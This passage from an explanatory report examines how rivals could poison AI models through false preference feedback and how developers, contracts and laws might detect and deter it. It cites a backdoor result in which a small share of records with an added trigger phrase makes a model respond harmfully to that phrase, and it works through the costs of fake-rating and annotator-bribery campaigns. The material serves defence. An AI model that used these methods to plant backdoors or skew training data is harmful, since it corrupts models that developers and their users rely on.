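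A developer can also use the model to search the preference data for unusual records. *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?* (Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) tested three kinds of anomaly detection, most of them developed for image recognition. The methods looked for records that were hard for the model to learn, that it represented differently from the rest, or that pushed its training in an unusual direction. None reliably found the false records when these made up 5 per cent of the data. Removing the records that were easiest to learn caught about 60 per cent of one type of false record but missed most of the others.

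These models had about 7 billion parameters, and newer methods designed for language may work better. For now, a developer shouldn't treat a clean result from this kind of scan as evidence that its data is honest.

Based on the same experiments, Pathmanathan and colleagues recommend a simpler check, which is to see whether anyone has altered the questions. When the false records had a phrase added to the question, 0.5 per cent of the data, or about 212 records, was enough to make a model respond harmfully to that phrase. Without the phrase, it took about 25 per cent to make the model harmful in general. The check would help against a contractor or dataset publisher, but not against someone who gives false ratings on genuine questions about a rival's product.

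A developer can train a second reward model without a suspicious group's ratings to see whether those ratings matter, even if it can't tell whether they are honest. This is much cheaper than retraining the chatbot. In the earlier vacuum cleaner example, removing the 200 false ratings would raise support for the brand from 36 to 60 per cent. A change that large would justify asking new people to judge the same answers, but it wouldn't prove sabotage. Removing the ratings of the only 40 nurses who rate answers about wound care could change the model just as much.

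The developer can also use the results to decide what to test before release. It can't ask the new model about every product, but it can ask about the subjects on which a few accounts supplied most of the feedback and compare the answers with the previous version's. The questions should be open-ended, because two-choice tests can exaggerate the effect of false feedback.

### Most flagged accounts may be honest

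Suppose 1 per cent of 100,000 accounts are false, and a detector catches 90 per cent of them while wrongly flagging 5 per cent of honest accounts. It flags 900 of the 1,000 false accounts and 4,950 of the 99,000 honest ones. Only 900 of the 5,850 flagged accounts, or about 15 per cent, are false.

A review site that punished all 5,850 would treat thousands of customers unfairly, but an AI developer can ignore their ratings without telling anyone and lose only about 5 per cent of its honest feedback. That loss is acceptable for most subjects, though the lost feedback may come mainly from people with unusual tastes or specialised questions, and theirs is hard to replace. The developer shouldn't accuse a competitor because of one flag.

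A second check with the same accuracy would again flag 810 of the false accounts and about 248 of the honest ones, so roughly 77 per cent of the accounts that failed both checks would be false. This assumes the checks make unrelated mistakes, but an honest person with odd habits may well fail both. The second check would also miss another 90 false accounts.

### Which checks to apply first

A developer should start with cheap checks that it can apply to every account, and save the expensive ones for the few subjects that still look suspicious. For user ratings, a sensible order is:

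1. Limit how much any one account can contribute on a subject.
2. Check sign-up records, connections between accounts and the timing of ratings.
3. Look for groups of accounts that keep rating the same unusual subjects.
4. Give less weight to users who seem careless, if they have rated enough answers to judge.
5. Train a reward model with and without the remaining suspicious groups, and ask randomly chosen people to judge the answers if the results differ.
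6. Test the new chatbot on those subjects before releasing it.

The contractor has already checked who the annotators are, so the developer should begin by giving them questions with known answers and repeating some comparisons. It should also compare the records it receives with the questions it sent out, in case someone has changed them.

Waiting a few weeks before training on new ratings would also help. Some accounts will look ordinary until they appear in a second campaign, and deleting a rating is much easier than removing its effect from a trained model.

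## Deterring rivals through penalties, contracts and payment rules

A rival that only wants money has no reason to attack if the cost of the attack and the expected penalty together exceed the expected gain. In the symbols of the earlier estimates, the condition is

$$K + \pi L > G$$

| Measure | What it mainly changes |
|---|---|
| Fines, damages and bad publicity | Loss after exposure, L |
| Investigations, rewards for informants, shared attack reports | Probability of exposure, π |
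| Identity checks, long rating histories | Cost, K |
| Filtering, training methods that limit each person's influence | Expected gain, G |

A large fine does little to deter a rival that doesn't expect to be caught. On the higher estimate for a large developer, the expected gain is $7.5 million and exposure costs $500 million. An extra fine of $100 million would lower the break-even chance of exposure only from 1.5 to 1.25 per cent. Suppose instead that the targeted company offered a reward for evidence of sabotage, and that this raised the chance of each of five participants talking from 0.3 to 2 per cent. The risk of exposure would rise from 1.5 to almost 10 per cent, and the expected penalty from $7.5 million to about $48 million. Nobody knows how people would respond to such a reward, but for a company that already has a lot to lose, a higher risk of exposure probably matters more than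 a higher fine.

### What fake-review laws prohibit

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, has had a specific rule against fake reviews since October 2024. A business may not create or sell a review that misrepresents whether the reviewer exists, whether they used the product, or what their experience with it was. It also may not pay for reviews on condition that they are positive, or that they are negative.

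The rule covers attacks on competitors, but only some of its bans do. In the text attached to the FTC's *Warning Letter* (2025), the ban on buying fake reviews applies only to reviews of the buyer's own business or products, so a hotel that pays for a false one-star review of the hotel next door doesn't break it. That hotel does break the ban on paying for a particular opinion, which has no such limit. A hotel that writes the false review itself breaks the ban on creating fake reviews.

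The maximum penalty is $53,088 per violation, according to the eCFR's *Adjustment of civil monetary penalty amounts* (2025). It usually rises with inflation, but the White House budget office told agencies to keep the 2025 amounts, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2026). If a court counted 100 fake reviews as 100 violations, the maximum would be about $5.3 million. The FTC's *Trade Regulation Rule on the Use of Consumer Reviews and Testimonials* (2024) says that courts decide how to count violations and may impose much smaller penalties. The agency must also show that the business knew, or that the circumstances made it plain, that its conduct was unfair or deceptive and against the rule. A company running a secret campaign against a competitor would find it hard to claim that it didn't know.

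British and European penalties can be much larger because they depend on the size of the company. In the UK, the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 prohibits anyone in business from submitting or commissioning a fake review of anyone's product. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can fine a company up to 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover without first going to court. For a company with yearly revenue of $50 billion, the maximum fine would be $5 billion, ten times the loss assumed in the estimates above.

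Since 2022, the EU has prohibited businesses from submitting or commissioning false consumer reviews "in order to promote products". A company that attacked a competitor might argue that it was not promoting any product, although it would presumably be trying to win the competitor's customers. When several countries pursue an infringement together, national law must allow a maximum fine of at least 4 per cent of the company's turnover in those countries.

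### How often anyone enforces them

For more than a year after the US rule took effect, the only known enforcement was the warning letters that the FTC sent to ten unnamed companies in December 2025. The National Law Review's *Seeing Stars* (2026) describes the first two cases, which followed in April and May 2026. One involved TruHeight, a supplement that its makers claimed would help children grow taller. The other involved Premium Home Service, which advertised local repair businesses that didn't exist and gave them five-star reviews. Both companies were accused of praising themselves, not of attacking a competitor.

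The TruHeight case ended in a $4 million judgment, but the company and its two principals will pay only $750,000 because they can't afford the rest, according to the FTC. That payment covers more than fake reviews, since much of the case was about health claims. Still, a penalty that size would matter to a small business. For the vacuum cleaner seller in the earlier example, who expected to gain $4,000 and lose $200,000 if caught, an extra $750,000 penalty would lower the break-even chance of exposure from 2 to about 0.4 per cent.

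The FTC has become more lenient towards companies whose software can write reviews. In 2024 it ordered Rytr, an AI writing service, to stop offering a tool that generated them. Mondaq, a legal news service, reports that in December 2025 the agency decided that its own complaint had been legally insufficient and that the order unduly burdened AI innovation. Businesses that post fake reviews remain liable, but the makers of general writing tools have less reason to fear the FTC.

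*Direct consumer enforcement* (Cochrane, 2026) reports that the UK's CMA has opened 20 investigations under its new powers and imposed fines of more than £11.8 million since April 2026. These totals cover consumer cases of all kinds, from airlines to car parks, so they show that the regulator uses its powers but are weak evidence of the risk to someone who buys reviews.

A case in Taiwan is much closer to the AI scenario. In 2013 the country's Fair Trade Commission fined Samsung 10 million Taiwan dollars, about $340,000, for paying people to criticise the phones of its Taiwanese competitor HTC in online forums and praise its own. Samsung took this risk against a local competitor even though it had a brand to protect. The fine was trivial for one of the largest companies in the world. The case began after someone published internal documents online, which suggests that a large company that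 does this has more to fear from its own employees and agencies than from software that looks for suspicious posts.

### Closing groups, suing brokers and naming offenders

Regulators and platforms have also acted against the intermediaries. In January 2020 Facebook promised the CMA that it would do more to find and remove groups that traded fake reviews. The trade continued, and after the CMA intervened again, Facebook removed another 16,000 groups by April 2021. New groups soon replaced those that Facebook deleted, according to He and colleagues, who followed Amazon review groups during part of that period. An organiser whose group is closed loses some members and a few days of work, which raises K only slightly.

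Lawsuits can do more because they threaten the organisers personally. In 2022 Amazon sued the administrators of more than 10,000 Facebook groups, partly to find out who they were. A court can order companies to hand over payment and account records that a platform could never get on its own, so a lawsuit can make exposure more likely even if it never brings in much money. The US rule also helps by making brokers liable for selling fake reviews. But suing thousands of small organisers is slow, particularly when they live abroad, and we can't tell from counts of lawsuits and closed groups how many sellers gave up.

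Public warnings are faster. Tripadvisor put a notice on an Irish hotel's page, where anyone thinking of booking a room could see it. An AI developer has no similar page where it can warn a competitor's customers, so it would have to publish its accusation and persuade people to believe it. In February 2026, Anthropic publicly accused three Chinese labs of covertly copying Claude. That evidently didn't deter Alibaba, which by Anthropic's account copied Claude on a huge scale a few months later, though copying is likely to be more profitable than sabotage.

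### Whether the rules cover ratings given to an AI model

The US rule almost certainly does not cover a false thumbs-down inside a chatbot, because it defines a consumer review as an evaluation that appears on a website or platform for receiving and displaying such evaluations. During the consultation, a trade association suggested removing the publication requirement. The FTC refused because an unpublished review "does not in and of itself deceive consumers". Ratings without text count only if the public can see them or the averages that include them.

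Votes on a public comparison site are a harder case. They look fairly similar to star ratings, because the site collects people's opinions of AI models and ranks the models by them. However, according to FTC staff guidance, the ban on fake reviews applies when reviewers misstate their experience, not when they misstate only their opinion. A recruit who reads both answers and votes for the worse one has had a real experience and misstated only their opinion. The company that paid for the vote might still have broken the ban on buying a particular opinion. If it used AI agents posing as people, it might also have falsely represented that the reviewers existed.

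The UK ban doesn't refer to publication in the same way, which leaves more room to argue that it covers private ratings. But the law protects people who are deciding what to buy, and a private rating never reaches them directly. A regulator would have to argue that a signal read only by a training program counts as a review.

Other laws may fit better, depending on how the false feedback got in.

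| Type of false feedback | Covered by the US review rule? | More promising legal grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Rating inside a chatbot | Almost certainly not | Terms of service, computer misuse |
| Annotator's judgement | No | Employment or supply contract, fraud, bribery |
| Vote on a public comparison site | Possibly | The site's terms, unfair competition |
| Record in a published dataset | Probably not | Fraud or computer misuse, if the publisher had a particular victim in mind |

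Terms of service usually prohibit users from interfering with a service, so the developer can close the accounts at once. Suing for damages is harder because the developer would have to prove who controlled the accounts and how much money the false ratings had cost it. It may be unable to separate the effects of those ratings from the effects of other changes to the model.

Computer misuse law was written with hackers in mind, but some of it is broader. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to send information to a computer and intentionally cause damage without authorisation, and it defines damage to include harm to the integrity of data or a system. A rival charged under the Act would answer that the developer had invited everyone to send ratings. The English High Court considered a similar argument in 2006, in the case of a teenager who had sent his former employer about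 five million emails. It accepted that a company consents to receive ordinary emails, but held that this consent doesn't cover emails intended to disrupt its system. The same reasoning could apply to ratings intended to damage a model, but that intention would be much harder to prove with 200 ordinary-looking ratings than with five million emails.

Fraud law applies most clearly to annotators. An annotator who takes a contractor's money for honest judgements and knowingly supplies false ones has obtained that money by deception, and a company that paid them to do it may also have committed bribery. The law applies less clearly to someone a competitor recruits to give false feedback on a free chatbot, because that person obtains only a few answers from the developer.

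The maker of a disparaged product has the weakest position. It has no contract with the attacker, and the US review rule gives private companies no right to sue. US law lets competitors sue each other for false statements in advertising, but here the attacker has only clicked a button, and the damaging statement comes later from someone else's chatbot. In its discussion of the rule, the FTC says that a business that posts fake reviews to make a competitor look guilty of faking them "might be liable" under the broader law against unfair and deceptive conduct. Until someone brings a test case, the maker can probably expect little more protection than that.

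Under the US rule, ordinary consumers aren't liable for the reviews they write, even if they're paid, so a recruit can report the company without admitting a violation. A law against false AI feedback could help expose campaigns by protecting recruits in the same way and penalising whoever organises them.

### The cost of distrust

A platform can remove false reviews, and its customers can respond to them by trusting reviews less. Gandhi and colleagues tried to measure these two responses separately on Amazon. They used data on the products in He and colleagues' Facebook study and on competing products, along with a survey that paid people for accurate estimates of how common fake reviews were. People estimated the overall number reasonably well but were poor at telling which products had fake reviews.

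The researchers then simulated the market with and without fake reviews, and with shoppers who trusted ratings fully or allowed for some fakery. They also let sellers adjust their prices.

| | Shoppers trust ratings fully | Shoppers expect some fakes |
|---|---|---|
| No fake reviews | Starting point | Slightly better off |
| Fake reviews present | Much worse off | Worse off by about $0.24, or 1% of the median price |

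Most of the harm came from fake reviews misleading shoppers into buying worse products. Distrust alone slightly helped shoppers, because sellers with good ratings have to compete more on price when those ratings impress people less. In the real market, with both effects present, the typical seller of fake-reviewed products could charge $0.23 more, while the typical honest seller had to charge $0.06 less.

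Gandhi and colleagues cite a larger estimate of the harm from being misled. In an online experiment by Akesson and others, fake reviews cost shoppers about 12 cents for every dollar they spent. The experiment left out price changes and the caution people learn over time, which may partly explain the larger estimate.

The simulations also suggest that Amazon has little financial reason to remove fake reviews. Its revenue rises when shoppers trust ratings, but also when fake reviews mislead them into buying more. Removing every fake review would slightly reduce its revenue. The loss would be larger if shoppers didn't know about it, because they would go on distrusting ratings that had become honest.

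Like a review site, an AI developer may have little commercial reason to stop one seller from using false feedback against another, because it may lose hardly any customers if its chatbot unfairly criticises one vacuum cleaner. The UK requires review sites to take reasonable steps against fake reviews, whereas the US rule exempts businesses that merely host reviews. Neither country places such a duty on developers that train on ratings.

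Distrust also harms a developer more than it harms Amazon's shoppers, because no price cut compensates the developer for the information it discards. In the earlier example, 60 per cent of honest ratings supported recommending a vacuum cleaner, and 200 false ones reduced that to 36 per cent. Suppose the developer cautiously moves every such figure halfway towards 50 per cent.

| | Developer trusts ratings | Developer moves halfway to 50% |
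|---|---|---|
| No attack | 60% (no error) | 55% (5 points too low) |
| Attack | 36% (24 points too low) | 43% (17 points too low) |

Caution reduces error by 7 points if there is an attack and increases it by 5 if there isn't. If the developer wants to minimise the average error, caution is worthwhile only when the chance of an attack on that subject exceeds about 42 per cent. If it considers large errors much worse than small ones, and so minimises the average squared error, the threshold falls to 8 per cent. Either way, it would make sense to distrust ratings only on a few suspicious subjects rather than on all of them.

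A rival could exploit this with a deliberately obvious attack. If the developer responded by ignoring user ratings in general, it would lose useful feedback even though the attack had not corrupted the model.

### Terms for contractors

A developer can impose its own penalties on contractors without a regulator to enforce them. The most useful contract term would probably require the contractor to disclose when another AI developer acquires a stake in it or a seat on its board, and allow the customer to leave immediately and have all records deleted. Several of Scale AI's customers reportedly pulled back after Meta's investment, so the threat of leaving is credible. The threat is weaker if every large contractor has some tie to a competitor, as could happen if Nvidia invests in Mercor.

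The contract should also let the developer audit the original records, including who made each judgement and when. A developer that sees only the finished dataset can't tell a bribed annotator's judgements from changes a manager made afterwards. Using separate teams for competing clients would reduce the number of people with access to both clients' work. Hiding the client's name from annotators would make bribery less useful, although an experienced annotator may recognise a model from its answers.

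A contract can require the contractor to pay a large sum if it supplies false data, but nobody can collect money the contractor doesn't have. A firm that earns $500,000 from a contract can hardly promise to cover a $50 million loss. In the TruHeight case, the payment was much smaller than the judgment.

For individual annotators, the chance of getting caught matters more than the size of the penalty. Suppose an annotator earns $2,000 a month, expects six more months of work, and has a 10 per cent chance of being dismissed for taking a bribe. The expected loss is $1,200, which is less than the $2,000 a rival might offer for 1,000 false judgements. If the contractor also held back $2,000 of pay until the data had passed later checks, the expected loss would rise only to $1,400. Doubling the chance of dismissal to 20 per cent, without holding back pay, would raise it to $2,400. Holding back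 pay is also unfair to the honest majority, some of whom might leave for a contractor that pays on time.

### Delays, random requests and shared reports

A delay before training on new ratings helps with detection and also makes an attack harder to plan, since the rival has to wait longer to learn whether its ratings had any effect. But honest complaints also take longer to affect training. A developer could shorten the delay for faults that many established users report and keep the full delay for subjects that few people rate.

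Using only a random tenth of the ratings that people volunteer would leave the share of false feedback about the same, because it discards honest and false ratings at the same rate. To reduce that share, the developer has to choose the raters at random instead. If a rival controls 200 of a million accounts, and every account is equally likely to receive a request, the rival will get about 0.02 per cent of the requests, however eager its recruits are to vote.

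If developers shared attack reports, anyone who targeted several companies would be more likely to be exposed. Suppose an agency runs campaigns on five chatbots, and each developer has a 5 per cent chance of identifying it. If they warn one another, the chance that all five learn about it is about 23 per cent. Review platforms already cooperate in this way. Amazon, Booking.com, Expedia, Glassdoor, Tripadvisor and Trustpilot formed a coalition in 2023, partly to share information about the brokers who sell fake reviews.

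AI developers would find this harder, because the suspect might be one of the members. A company that received the reports would learn what its competitors could detect, and it might plant evidence against someone else. A member of the public raised that danger with the FTC, which replied that the victim wouldn't be liable because it had neither written nor bought the reviews. Developers have no such legal process for resolving false accusations. They could share technical details of suspicious accounts through a neutral organisation and name a suspect only once they had better evidence, such as payment records.

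### Training methods that limit each person's influence

Developers can also try to remove the incentive to lie by changing how they combine people's judgements. Kleine Buening and colleagues showed that a single strategic annotator can, in the worst case, make a model almost arbitrarily bad. They also proved that no strategyproof method, meaning one under which annotators cannot gain by lying, can guarantee k annotators more than 1/k of the total benefit they would get from the best possible model. For 100 annotators, that is 1 per cent.

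Their proof treats training as an election. Gibbard and Satterthwaite proved that a voting rule nobody can manipulate must either always follow one particular voter or always choose between the same two options. That voter may want the opposite of what everyone else wants, and the two options may be nearly worthless to everyone. Like the result about a single liar, this describes the worst case, and annotators who broadly agree would lose much less.

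Kleine Buening and colleagues therefore propose a compromise that is almost strategyproof. Their method estimates a separate reward function for each annotator, which gives a weight to each feature of an answer, such as brevity or politeness. It then takes the median of the annotators' weights for each feature.

Suppose five annotators give brevity weights of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The average and the median are both 3. If the last annotator claims a weight of 100 instead, the average rises to 22 but the median stays at 3, so exaggerating achieves nothing. If that annotator claims −100 to do damage, the average falls to −18 but the median falls only to 2. The saboteur still has some influence, but no more than anyone else who gives a low number.

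The method also allows for uncertainty. An annotator's weights are only estimates, so the method considers a range of plausible medians and picks the model that does best under the least favourable of them. If d is the number of features, n the number of comparisons from each annotator and k the number of annotators, then, ignoring constants and logarithms, the theory gives these limits:

$$\text{gain from lying} \lesssim \kappa\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}, \qquad \text{loss of quality} \lesssim \sqrt{\frac{d}{k}} + \kappa^{*}k\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

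The two κ terms are larger when an annotator's comparisons reveal less about the features that matter. Quadrupling the number of comparisons each person makes would halve the limit on what anyone could gain by lying. In the second limit, doubling the number of annotators reduces the first part of the loss but doubles the second part, unless each person also makes four times as many comparisons.

This could work for a contractor's annotators, who may each judge thousands of answers, but it suits chatbot users badly because most rate only a few. The theory also assumes that the developer knows all the relevant features and can adjust each one independently, but shortening an answer often means removing detail.

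The median's more serious weakness against a competitor is that it protects only while most annotators are honest. If three of the five annotators claim −100, the median is −100. A rival can easily reach a majority on a subject that few people rate, and can open a new account for every vote. The method therefore needs identity checks to work, and even then it offers little protection to an obscure product.

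### Paying people to be honest

Several researchers have designed payments that make honesty the best strategy, usually by adapting the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, a method from auction theory. In this mechanism, each person says how much an outcome is worth to them, and anyone whose statement changes the result pays an amount equal to the loss this causes everyone else.

Suppose three annotators must choose between a formal and a casual style. The formal style is worth $4 more to one and $3 more to another, while the casual style is worth $5 more to the third. The formal style wins by $7 to $5. If the third annotator claims $10 instead, the casual style wins, but that annotator then owes the others $7 for something worth only $5 and would have done better by telling the truth.

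Suppose the third person works for a competitor that would gain $10,000 if the model adopted the casual style. The competitor can honestly state that amount, pay the $7 and get what it wants. The mechanism stops people from exaggerating what an outcome is worth to them, but it doesn't exclude someone who profits from making the product worse. To deter the competitor, the payment would have to include the losses of the developer and all its customers, which no annotator could afford. Kleine Buening and colleagues say that payment schemes are often impractical even for ordinary annotators.

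A simpler scheme pays annotators a bonus when they agree with a colleague who judged the same answers. In the earlier example of an 80 to 20 split, honest annotators agree with a colleague 68 per cent of the time and saboteurs 20 per cent, so a bonus of 10 cents per match would cost a saboteur about $48 over 1,000 judgements. A rival prepared to pay a $2,000 bribe would raise it to $2,048 to cover the loss. The bonus gives careless annotators a reason to concentrate, but it also rewards guessing what others will say, which would discourage honest minority opinions.

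Rewarding accuracy with influence may work better against an outsider, since influence is what the outsider wants. Kleine Buening and colleagues describe a proposal by Hao and Duan for a system that learns over time which annotators are most accurate and gives their judgements more weight. A rival would first have to supply honest feedback, which would improve the model it wants to damage. If a chatbot counted an account's ratings only after its first 50 on other subjects, a campaign of 200 false ratings from 20 accounts would first need 1,000 honest ones. At 50 cents each, these would raise the campaign's cost from $110 to $610, or to much less if AI agents did the work. The added cost wouldn't stop a large company, but it might put off the small seller with an expected gain of $4,000, especially if the seller also had to pay someone to manage the accounts for several months.
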